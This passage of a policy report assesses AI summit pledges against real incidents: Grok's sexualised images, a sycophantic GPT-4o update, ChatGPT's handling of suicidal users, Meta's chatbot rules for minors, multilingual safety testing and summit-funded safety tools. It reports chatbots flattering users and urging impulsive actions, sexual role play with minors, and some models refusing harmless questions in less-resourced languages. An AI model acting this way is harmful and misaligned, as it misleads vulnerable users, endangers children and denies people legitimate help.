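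Images that Grok had already made were also slow to come down. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still hosted on Grok, and that they came down after the magazine contacted the company. In July Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

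Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October and could lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this immediately, but the fault was not directly related to Grok. The European Commission's case, opened on 26 January, was still pending in early December. Neither investigation has produced findings on Grok so far, so their effect on Grok has come from their being opened.

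### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI reversed a flawed update to ChatGPT within a few days. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It praised bad ideas, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions".

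For this update, OpenAI added people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the scores used in training. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the new score probably pushed the model towards agreement. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes also weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's behaviour specification already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before launch measured it. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user feedback and launched it.

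By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from monitoring and user feedback that something was wrong, and users were posting examples all over social media. The company rewrote the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about a day. It could move this fast because it ran every part of the product and still had the previous version. It also had little to lose by going back, since the fault was annoying customers.

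More importantly, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when its metrics were good. Before that, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Like the Seoul commitments, this promise is voluntary, but it is more specific about everyday behaviour than anything the companies signed there.

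### The lawsuits and the protections for teenagers

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports that the family alleges ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its protections. Seven more lawsuits over suicides and mental breakdowns followed in November.

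On the day of the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on. A week later, on 2 September, it announced a 120-day plan. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that the company would send some conversations showing acute distress to a slower model that follows the safety rules more consistently, strengthen protections for teenagers and let people add trusted contacts. OpenAI released parental controls on 29 September, about five weeks after the suit. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detected signs of self-harm.

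OpenAI's own documents suggest that the lawsuit sped up the plan, though the company presented it as a continuation of existing work, and some of it was. In May, OpenAI had written that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. It promised then to add tests for sycophancy, but not for emotional reliance. It added emotional reliance tests to its standard set for future models only in October, two months after the Raine suit, when it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

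The October document also shows how poorly the product had been doing. On more than a thousand deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable replies 27% of the time, and the new version did so 92% of the time. For suicide and self-harm, the score rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI marked these tests automatically against its own definition of a good reply, and they are harder than ordinary use. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers about self-harm from the new model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

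A jump from 27% to 92% in about two months suggests that the problem was not especially hard to reduce once OpenAI decided to measure it. The August model came out three months after the company said it would take people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice more seriously.

### Why a small failure rate matters

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is more than a million people a week (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*).

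| What the conversations suggest | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The table also doesn't measure harm done by ChatGPT, because many of these people would have been in distress without it, and some may have found it helpful.

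Even if ChatGPT responds well to 99% of the people in the second row, the remaining 1% is 12,000 people a week. A hospital with a 1% error rate can look into each error, but a company with this many users won't know about most of its errors unless someone complains or sues. A test with a few hundred conversations could easily miss a failure that affects thousands of people.

Suicidal users are also harder to detect because they are rare. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would correctly flag about 1.1 million people each week and wrongly flag about 8 million, so seven out of eight alarms would be false. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The false alarms are a good argument for mild responses, such as switching to a more careful model or showing a helpline number, which do little damage when the detector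 is wrong. Alerting a parent or the police is riskier.

### Meta's rules for talking to children

In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role play with test accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured, but it stopped accounts registered to minors from having sexual role play with its main assistant. Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' replies to under-18s over 30 days. At that rate, if a million teenagers each received fifty replies in a month, 10,000 of those replies would be sexual.

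The underlying rules stayed in place until August. On 14 August Reuters published details of an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, which Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved. It allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The rules don't show how many children had such conversations, but Meta said that year that its assistant had a billion monthly users.

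OpenAI's written rules prohibited flattery, but ChatGPT had flattered people anyway because nobody tested for it. Meta's rules allowed a model to flirt with a child, so a model that did so could still have passed a test of whether it followed the rules.

After the Reuters story, a US senator opened an investigation, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about children's safety. On 29 August, fifteen days after publication, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and was limiting which AI characters teenagers could use. It announced parental controls in October. In January 2026, it said it would block teenagers from all its AI characters until a new version was ready, though they could keep using the main assistant.

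The press clearly caused the first change, since Meta deleted the passages when a reporter asked about them. The later changes had several possible causes, including the senator, the attorneys general, a federal inquiry into companion chatbots and a child-safety trial in New Mexico due to start in February.

### Was everyday harm the summits' business?

Defenders of the summits can argue that the meetings were not meant to address these harms. Governments and companies met to deal with rare catastrophes that no country could handle alone, and they had national regulators, consumer law and courts for everything else. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, issued at the end of the Seoul summit, gives help with building biological and chemical weapons as its example of a severe risk. A chatbot that flatters people or undresses them in pictures falls far below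 that level of severity. There is also a practical case for a narrow agenda, because a summit that takes on every harm may achieve nothing on any of them.

The defence is right about the thresholds, but societal harms were on the agenda from the start. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed them among the subjects of the Bletchley summit. Ministers also said, in a statement published by the UK Parliament, that the new safety institute would explore all risks, including bias and misinformation.

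The Seoul text also covers risks below its thresholds. According to the copy of the UK government announcement, companies agreed under commitment I to assess "the risks" of their models, without the word "severe", and to consider "foreseeable use and misuse". X's own staff had foreseen that people would use an image editor to undress strangers, so on a plain reading, xAI should have assessed that risk before release. But the duty to stop applies only to severe risks above a company's thresholds, so xAI could have assessed and recorded the danger and still launched the product.

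The preamble has the same weakness. Its wider promises did cover everyday harm, but companies could keep them without protecting anybody. Companies promised to report which uses of their models are inappropriate. Grok's acceptable use policy already banned the sexualisation of children, as Bloomberg noted, so xAI had arguably kept that promise even though Grok broke the policy. Companies also promised to prioritise research on societal risks. OpenAI had done research on emotional reliance but did not use it when deciding what to release in April 2025. Finally, they promised to help users recognise AI-made images, but that did not help women on X, where everyone could see that Grok had made the pictures.

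The defence's other claim, that somebody else was handling consumer harm, is partly true. Regulators got X to act within days, which no summit has done. But regulation also had gaps. Ofcom could investigate X but not the standalone Grok service, because Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover images made with that service, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The US federal government largely did not intervene, according to *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026).

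These bodies also acted after users were harmed. Companies had promised in Seoul to check products before release, and a few hundred test prompts would have exposed Grok's behaviour before December. Adding tests for sexual images of real people, and for how products respond to suicidal users and children, would have cost the signatories very little compared with testing for biological weapons. Governments could have asked for these tests in New Delhi in February 2026, but the declaration left out child safety, even though India, the host, had begun looking into Grok a month earlier.

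Summit pledges would still be a poor way to fix a product already in use. X acted when it faced blocks and investigations, and Meta acted when its rulebook was about to appear in the news. A pledge creates neither kind of pressure. The table lists the closest pledge in each case and what prompted the change.

| Case | Closest Seoul pledge | Trigger | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | Assess foreseeable misuse before release | Governments and regulators, alongside bad publicity | Limited to paying users on 8 January; wider limits on X on 14 January; app and website still produced such images in late January |
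| ChatGPT's sycophancy, April 2025 | Assess risks before release; report limitations | User feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring | New system prompt in about two days; rollback began the next day; sycophancy tests added to the release process |
| ChatGPT and self-harm, 2025 | Prioritise research on societal risks | Probably the Raine lawsuit, which sped up existing work | Plan after one week; parental controls after five; new standard tests after two months |
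| Meta's chatbots and minors, 2025–26 | Assess foreseeable use before release | News reports, then pressure from politicians and state officials | Passages deleted when Reuters asked; new training announced 15 days after the story; AI characters closed to teenagers the following year |

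## What have the New Delhi pledges on languages and usage data delivered?

Signatories have done work that fits both New Delhi commitments, on usage data and on language testing, but much of it began before the February 2026 summit. The usage data isn't due until the Geneva summit in June 2027. The companies did not promise to fix the problems their tests find, so they could keep both commitments without improving their chatbots.

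### What the companies promised

Only the first commitment, on usage data, has a deadline. Companies will publish statistics from anonymised usage records "by the next AI Summit", according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026), a news agency report that closely follows the commitments' text. They can publish the statistics themselves or contribute to an international project. The aim is to give governments better evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity.

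Under the second commitment, companies will evaluate "multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts". They may choose which tests to use and which AI systems to test first. They also promised to work with local organisations on tests for underrepresented languages. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) lists datasets and benchmarks among the things this work should produce.

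| | Usage data | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Publish aggregated statistics | Evaluate models in some languages and cultural contexts |
| Deadline | The next summit, in June 2027 | None |
| Minimum standard | None | None |
| Duty to publish | Yes, directly or through an international project | None |
| What each company chooses | Categories and level of detail | Languages, tests and AI systems |

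In the language pledge, the companies promised only to evaluate their models' "capabilities" in different languages, which need not include safety. A company could test how well its model summarises Tamil news and never check how it replies to a suicidal user in Tamil. Some accounts make the pledge sound stronger than it is. An Indian government press release, NeGD's *‘Ask Our Experts’ Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), describes it as a promise to develop multilingual AI. *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), from the consultancy DGA Group, describes it as extending safety testing to other languages.

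*The Big Picture* (2026), by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven of the thirteen signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also signed in Seoul. The other four, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, are Indian. The consultancy expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, an OECD reporting scheme that began around the time of the Paris summit. Elham Tabassi of Brookings (2026) has called frameworks of this kind "a credible mechanism for demonstrating responsible AI practice". However, companies join the OECD scheme voluntarily and write their own reports.

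### Why safeguards can weaken outside English

A model learns how to behave from examples, and developers have far more examples in English than in any other language. Even a widely spoken language can have little material for a model to learn from. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) studied twelve South Asian languages with more than 1.2 billion speakers between them. They attribute the shortage to patchy web and Wikipedia coverage, varied spelling and scattered digital resources. Developers also have fewer examples in these languages of the replies they want a model to give or avoid.

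Filters have the same weakness, and one trained on English examples of abuse may not recognise a caste slur in Odia. *IndicGuard* (2026) argues that the usual safety methods, including filters, have made models safer in English and other well-resourced languages, but that researchers have barely studied how well these methods work in other cultures. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that safeguards designed mainly for English often miss harmful requests in languages with little training data.

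Developers could find these gaps by testing, but good tests are scarcest in the languages where they are most needed. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 public benchmarks, or standard tests, covering 219 languages. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. The 160 languages with the fewest resources typically had tests for one to three, often translation or judging whether a text is positive or negative. There were almost no safety tests for those languages.

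When each language in each dataset is counted separately, 56% of the material was translated from English and only 36% was originally written in the language. Translation is cheap, but it carries over the assumptions of whoever wrote the English version. It can also inflate scores, because a model trained on the English test may have memorized the answers.

The marking can also be unreliable. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges often rate replies in less-resourced languages differently from people, and the Singapore-led government tests had the same problem.

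### One cough, two tests

A health question shows what a translated test can miss. Suppose a developer's English test, written for American users, includes the question "I have had a cough for three weeks. What should I do?" The marking guide lists common causes, such as a lingering cold, asthma or acid reflux, and advice to see a doctor if the cough gets worse. The chatbot's reply covers all of this and passes. The developer then translates the question and the guide into Hindi, and the chatbot passes again by giving the same advice in good Hindi.

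Now suppose an Indian health worker writes the test. Tuberculosis is common in India, and Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues warn in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026) that a translated health test may leave out Indian users' questions about it. The health worker's guide would require the reply to mention tuberculosis and tell the person to get tested. The same Hindi reply would now fail, although everything in it is true.

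The choice of questions also affects the score. Suppose the chatbot answers 90% of general health questions well in Hindi, but only 50% of questions about tuberculosis. On a translated test with two tuberculosis questions in every hundred, it would score 89.2% (98 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5). On a test written for clinics that see a lot of the disease, with twenty in every hundred, it would score 82% (80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5). Neither average shows that half of the chatbot's advice on tuberculosis is bad, so developers also need scores for each topic.

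Local people can improve a test's wording as well as its subject matter, because they can supply details that translators working from an English list would have no reason to ask about. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, worked with India's community health workers on a set of tests called Samiksha. Bhatia and colleagues report that the health workers' input showed which terms people use when asking about their health and how long they want the answers to be.

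Even a locally written test can miss dangerous answers if it checks only whether the model refuses harmful requests. Suppose a patient writes that she has stopped taking her tuberculosis tablets because she feels better, and asks what to eat to regain weight. The chatbot has no reason to refuse, but if it supplies only a meal plan, it goes along with a dangerous decision. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* argues that existing multilingual safety tests miss this kind of agreement.

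### How much models differ between languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, who work at Oracle, used 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls. Researchers who knew the region wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into the twelve languages, keeping the intent rather than the literal wording. Ten models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and Llama 4, produced 60,000 replies, which GPT-4o labelled.

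GPT-4o labelled 50.5% of the replies safe, 18.7% unsafe and 12.4% ambiguous, and the other 18.4% were refusals. Grok 3 had the highest share of safe replies, at 84%, while almost half of the replies from an older Qwen model were unsafe. Claude refused 27% of the time. A refusal may be the right response to a hateful prompt, but some models also refused harmless questions in less-resourced scripts, which makes them less useful to people who already have fewer alternatives.

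Only 12.8% of the study's prompts got the same label in every language. This figure can be low even when most labels match, because one different label out of twelve counts as disagreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the model's usual label, all twelve would match only about 12% of the time (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12). A refusal in Hindi and a safe answer in Odia also count as disagreement, even if neither would harm anyone.

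Some of the disagreement probably came from GPT-4o, which judged the replies. Bilingual reviewers checked 3,000 of them, and their agreement with GPT-4o was about 0.64, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The 60,000 replies include none to English prompts, so the 12.8% shows how much the South Asian languages differ from one another, not how far they lag behind English. Nearly one reply in five was unsafe, which was a poor starting point, but developers have since replaced most of these models with better ones, so the exact rates are out of date.

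*Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) compares social and cultural bias in models' replies to 2,604 prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The researchers analysed 14,988 bias scores from ten models. Among open models, replies to English prompts were the least biased on average and replies to Bengali prompts the most. Among closed models, replies to English prompts were the most biased.

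That reversal complicates the common view that models are safest in English. It concerns only bias, and a model that is fairer in Tamil than in English could still give worse medical advice in Tamil. Even so, developers have to test every language, including English, for each kind of harm, rather than treat English as the safe standard for the others.

### What signatories did before and after the summit

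Several signatories were already working on Indian languages when they made the pledge. The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a global AI commons* reports that Anthropic had started improving its training data in ten Indian languages about six months earlier. This work could help users more than a test would, but the pledge cannot have caused it.

| Work | Signatory | Timing | Type |
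|---|---|---|---|
| Better training data in ten Indian languages | Anthropic | Began about six months before the summit | Improvement to models |
| Samiksha health tests | Microsoft, with partners | Under way in 2025 | Evaluation |
| Tests with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI | Anthropic | Announced around the summit | Evaluation |
| Two models covering 22 Indian languages | Sarvam AI | Launched around the summit | New product |
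| Models covering more than 70 languages | Cohere | Launched around the summit | New product |
| Audit of 51 multilingual benchmarks | Microsoft | Published in October 2026 | Research on tests |

Anthropic's work with the three Indian organisations most closely matches what companies promised. Digital Green advises farmers and Adalat AI builds tools for courts, so they should know what a useful answer looks like in their fields. Karya collects language data from people across India. The Sarvam and Cohere models match the pledges less closely, because they must have been in development well before February and because supporting a language is different from testing how well a model works in it.

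The audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, three of whom are at Microsoft Research India, is the clearest example of later work at a signatory. They cite the New Delhi pledge as a reason multilingual tests matter. But in April Bhatia and colleagues described what seems to be an earlier version, so the work may have started before the summit or soon after it. The audit covers public benchmarks and does not report how Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, performs in Marathi or Telugu.

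Companies that want to keep the promise have more tools than they did in February. *IndicGuard* provides a dataset and filters for Indian languages, and tests the filters on six languages that were absent from their training data. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) provides an open set of tests for Indian languages and culture. It runs on Inspect, software from Britain's AI safety institute, so a product of the Bletchley summit now helps with the kind of testing companies promised in New Delhi.

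It is unclear how much say local partners will have. In the Singapore-led government test, Kenya marked the Kiswahili replies and wrote that part of the analysis. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and classes the arrangement as "extractive collaboration". A company could give an Indian partner the same limited role and still say that it had worked with local organisations.

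### What usage data can tell governments

Some companies were already publishing usage data before the summit. Anthropic launched its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, in February 2025, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Either company could keep the New Delhi promise by publishing another similar report. The pledge will have achieved more if signatories that have never published such data do so before the Geneva summit.

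The data could be valuable because it records what people typed, while surveys depend on what they remember and are willing to admit. A labour ministry could see whether accountants mostly ask a chatbot to check their work or hand over whole tasks, and whether that changes from year to year. An education ministry could find out that students in one state use AI much less than students in another, and investigate why.

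Comparing companies will be much harder, because each chooses its own categories. If a teacher asks for a lesson plan, one company might file the conversation under education and another under writing. Suppose a company files 5% of its conversations under education and another 5%, all lesson plans, under writing. Moving the lesson plans to education would double that category's share to 10%, even if people used AI exactly as before. Governments would need common definitions, or at least an explanation of each company's rules, before they could add the figures together.

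Like translated tests, categories can carry assumptions from one country to another. Anthropic's index sorts work conversations using a US government database of occupations and their tasks. This suits a software engineer in Bengaluru reasonably well but poorly suits someone who grows vegetables, keeps two cows and works on building sites between harvests. Such people make up a large part of the Indian workforce that ministers want to understand.

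To protect privacy, companies also usually leave out groups with very few users, so speakers of small languages can be missing from the results. Each company sees only its own traffic, and when someone runs a downloaded open model on a laptop, the developer learns nothing about how that person uses it. The statistics also omit people who gave up on chatbots because the answers in their language were bad.

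Most importantly, a count of conversations doesn't measure the quality of the replies. The pledge also concerns the use of AI "for economic purposes", so it isn't aimed at the figures that matter most for safety. OpenAI's 2025 estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent is one of the most useful pieces of usage data any company has published, and the pledge would not have required it.

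### Measuring without repairing

Even so, these pledges have more to do with most people's experience of AI than Seoul's thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks do. *Inspect India Evals* notes that farmers already use AI advice in Marathi, Punjabi, Odia, Assamese and Konkani. A developer that has never tested its model in Konkani cannot tell farmers whether the advice it gives in that language is right. Bhatia and colleagues, who work on technology and civil rights, called the language pledge "a massive step forward" after years of campaigning by researchers and advocates.

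Measuring a problem can also lead a company to fix it, as it did when OpenAI began testing how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. But OpenAI was also facing the Raine lawsuit and heavy press coverage. A farmer who loses a crop after bad AI advice in Konkani is unlikely to attract that kind of attention, and the language may have too few paying customers to make a fix commercially worthwhile.

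The New Delhi pledge does nothing to offset that lack of pressure. It has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. A company could find that its chatbot gives poor advice on tuberculosis in Hindi, release it anyway and tell nobody, without breaking the pledge.

Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities that helped with the tests what has improved. They also want independent testers, because a company that picks its own evaluators can avoid those likely to find problems. Besides better tests, they say, developers need more training data in neglected languages and might do better with smaller models that each cover a family of related languages.

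Companies can weaken even the measurement by choosing languages that already have many tests. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 of the datasets that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined, while many other languages appear in only one. (The paper puts the share of such languages at 36% in one place and at 48 of 219, or 22%, in another.) A company could run its models through existing Hindi and Spanish tests at little cost and truthfully report that it had evaluated them in multiple languages. A new test in Odia or Konkani would cost more and probably produce a lower score, but the company would learn something new from it.

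## Have the tools launched at summits reached users?

Summits also launch software, funds and shared libraries, which can reach people more directly than company pledges can. The most successful case so far is ROOST, a nonprofit that launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 and gives away software for keeping online platforms safe. Bluesky, a social network with tens of millions of users, runs ROOST's main tool. Most of the other programmes from Paris and New Delhi are still prototypes, libraries or plans, and there is little evidence that any programme, including ROOST, has reduced harm.

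The table places each programme at one of four stages. "Announced" means someone has promised it. "Operating" means it exists and works, if only as a prototype. "Adopted" means an organisation other than its maker uses it in a live service. "Shown to help" means someone has measured an improvement for the people it is meant to serve. On the evidence here, no programme has reached the last stage.

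| Programme | Summit | Stage | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey, ROOST's rules engine | Paris | Adopted | Bluesky runs it on its live network |
| Coop, ROOST's review software | Paris | Adopted, on a small scale | Kyodo, a platform with a small team, uses it |
| ROOST's library of safety models | Paris | Operating | Other organisations can download the models |
| Current AI's grants | Paris | Operating | $3.2 million to four organisations by July 2026 |
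| Alpha Chat, Current AI's chatbot | Paris | Operating, as an experiment | Working prototype |
| Sunno Sutra, a handheld AI device | New Delhi | Operating, as a prototype | Demonstration at the summit |
| Global AI Impact Commons | New Delhi | Operating, as of April 2026 | Holds records of AI projects |
| Shared repository of safety tests | New Delhi | Announced | A working group's proposal |
| Adalat AI's court tools | New Delhi | Adopted | Indian courtrooms use them |

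### What ROOST gives away

ROOST stands for Robust Open Online Safety Tools. Its software is open source, so anyone may read, change and run the code for free. ROOST makes tools for organisations that host other people's posts and messages rather than for the public, so Bluesky's users see Osprey's effects on their feeds but never Osprey itself.

Osprey is a rules engine. A platform sends it a record of each event, such as a new account or a post, and Osprey checks the event against rules the platform's staff have written. A rule might block any account less than an hour old that sends the same link to fifty strangers, and staff can tighten it if scammers adapt. Coop sends flagged posts, images and profiles to human reviewers, and it can report child sexual abuse material to the American clearing house that collects such reports.

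ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* also describes a library of AI models that detect harmful content. One, gpt-oss-safeguard, came from OpenAI's own safety systems. A platform writes its policy in ordinary language, and the model judges whether content breaks it. Another, PolicyLM, reads a policy and scores content from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. Mistral contributed a small model that classifies text and images.

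These models are the part of ROOST's work closest to the AI products people talk to, because a chatbot company can use one to filter users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Mila, a Canadian research institute, has made a filter that looks for signs of suicide risk during a conversation. A start-up without a safety team could install it instead of training its own. However, the platforms that ROOST names as users of Osprey are social and messaging services, not chatbots.

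### Who pays for ROOST, and who runs its tools

Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord formed ROOST, which started with $28 million, according to ROOST. Its partners also include Microsoft, Mozilla and several foundations. Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, built Osprey and donated it. ROOST bought the code behind Coop from Cove, a company that already had customers. The Paris summit therefore gave the sponsors a date and an audience, but it created neither tool. ROOST then made the private software available to everyone.

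Bluesky's use of Osprey is the best evidence that releasing these tools was worthwhile. Bluesky needed better tools for investigating abuse as it grew from about 15 million users in November 2024 to about 39 million in September 2025, according to Chang's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey*. When ROOST (2025) announced Osprey and Coop in July 2025, Bluesky was only planning to adopt Osprey. Osprey now handles more than 45 million events and 100,000 enforcement actions a day at Bluesky, according to Blaede and Bertucio's *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*.

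Discord's *How ROOST Is Advancing Online Safety* gives a much larger figure of more than 360 million users on platforms that use open-source safety tools. Bluesky's 39 million would be about a ninth of that. Many of the rest are probably Discord's own users, and Discord did not need a summit to use software it had written itself. The total also includes people the tools have never affected.

None of these figures shows that users are safer. A hundred thousand enforcement actions a day could include many mistakes, and the number could rise because abuse increased. Better evidence would be how many users saw a scam before and after Bluesky adopted Osprey, how long harmful posts stayed up, and how often appeals succeeded. ROOST and Discord also have an interest in the tools looking good.

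The evidence for Coop is about cost. In ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, an unnamed adopter estimates that Coop cut its spending on safety tools by about 95%. A saving that large could determine whether a small platform has proper review software at all, but it doesn't show that the adopter caught more abuse.

*ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) acknowledged that some of the most urgently needed open-source tools, especially for child safety, were still unavailable ten months after ROOST's launch. Coop 1.0 filled part of that gap in June 2026. In November ROOST began studying how accurately existing tools detect child sexual abuse material. The results should help platforms choose between detectors, but a detector protects people only if a platform installs it and acts on what it finds.

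### Current AI has raised far more than it has granted

Current AI, a nonprofit, also launched in Paris, with about fourteen times ROOST's initial funding. It wants to build a "public option" for AI that is free to everyone and owned by no single company. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, compares the idea to the World Wide Web. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) reported an investment of $400 million and listed the French government, Google, Salesforce and the MacArthur Foundation among the funders.

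In *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, Stanciuc (2026) put the commitments at just over $400 million in July 2026, including €100 million from France. That was little more than at the launch seventeen months earlier, and about 16% of the $2.5 billion that Current AI hopes to mobilise over five years. Its first grants, shared among four organisations, came to $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the money committed.

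By July 2026, Current AI had given out less than 1% of the $400 million that people remember from the summit as grants. It also spends money on building things itself, and a new fund has good reason to choose its first projects carefully.

The most visible product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that Current AI and its partners built in seven weeks from open-source parts. It runs on Apertus, an open model, and EPFL is one of the Swiss universities that developed it. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* describes a chatbot that does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. Alpha Chat tells users how much time and energy they have spent, lets them delete all their data with one click, and shows which software tools it is using during a conversation.

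A company whose income depends on keeping users engaged might not make these choices, but they do not replace safety testing. Current AI chose Apertus for its openness, governance, languages and the traceable origins of its components. EPFL does not mention any test of how Alpha Chat replies to a sick or suicidal user. Such testing matters more than an energy counter if the prototype is to become a public service.

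Current AI has also published the Gap Map, an index of open-source AI. Willison (2026) reports that the first version covers 421 products from 228 organisations in detail and leaves about 24,400 other items unscored. Developers can use the index to find components and see what nobody has built yet, but its benefit to everyone else depends on what developers do with it.

### A handheld for people without English or internet

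At the New Delhi summit, Current AI and Bhashini, the Indian government's language-technology programme, showed Sunno Sutra, a handheld device that people talk to. Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026) reports that the prototype supports more than 22 languages and answers questions without an internet connection, because the AI models run on the device. It might one day help the farmer Stanciuc describes in rural India, who speaks no English and wants to know what is wrong with a dying plant she has photographed.

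The farmer cannot rely on Sunno Sutra yet. The Tribune's *Digital India Bhashini Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch Vyoma Innovation* calls it a reference device, a design for others to build on, and reports that its makers followed it with an innovation challenge for developers. Someone still has to turn the design into a product, get it to villages at a price people can afford, and check its advice on crops.

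Working offline makes that last job harder. It protects privacy and suits places with a poor signal, but the company can't see when the device gives bad advice. If it tells a hundred farmers to use the wrong pesticide, the developer may hear about it only when someone complains, and a correction can reach each device only when it next connects. The developer of the finished product will need agricultural experts to test it in each language before it goes on sale, because there will be few chances to fix it afterwards.

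### How a ministry would use the Global AI Impact Commons

The Global AI Impact Commons is a library of AI projects that governments and public bodies can copy. Singh and colleagues explain that many promising projects never get beyond a trial, and that officials in other countries who face the problems these projects address have no good way to learn about them. Each entry uses a standard format to record a project's outcomes, partners and measures of success, along with the technology, money and staff it needs.

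A justice ministry in Africa that wants to reduce court delays could look up Adalat AI, whose tools Indian courts use, and find that the project needs few resources and has worked in a common-law system. The tools are more likely to suit the ministry's courts if those courts share that legal tradition. Singh and colleagues report that pilots are already under way in Africa, though they do not say that anyone discovered Adalat AI through the Commons. A hospital could also use the library to check whether a diagnostic tool needs equipment or trained staff that the hospital lacks.

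Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India, which helped to build the Commons, ask whether it will join a growing list of well-meant international projects that few people use. Someone has to verify new entries and update old ones, which requires a permanent host and steady funding. Otherwise, a ministry could plan its budget around a tool that has since changed its price or stopped working.

They also want the Commons to include projects that failed or hurt users. If ten hospitals try the same tool and it helps in three, a library that lists only successes will include those three and omit the other seven. A health minister reading it would reasonably conclude that the tool works, even though it failed in most of the hospitals that tried it.

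### The shared repository of safety tests

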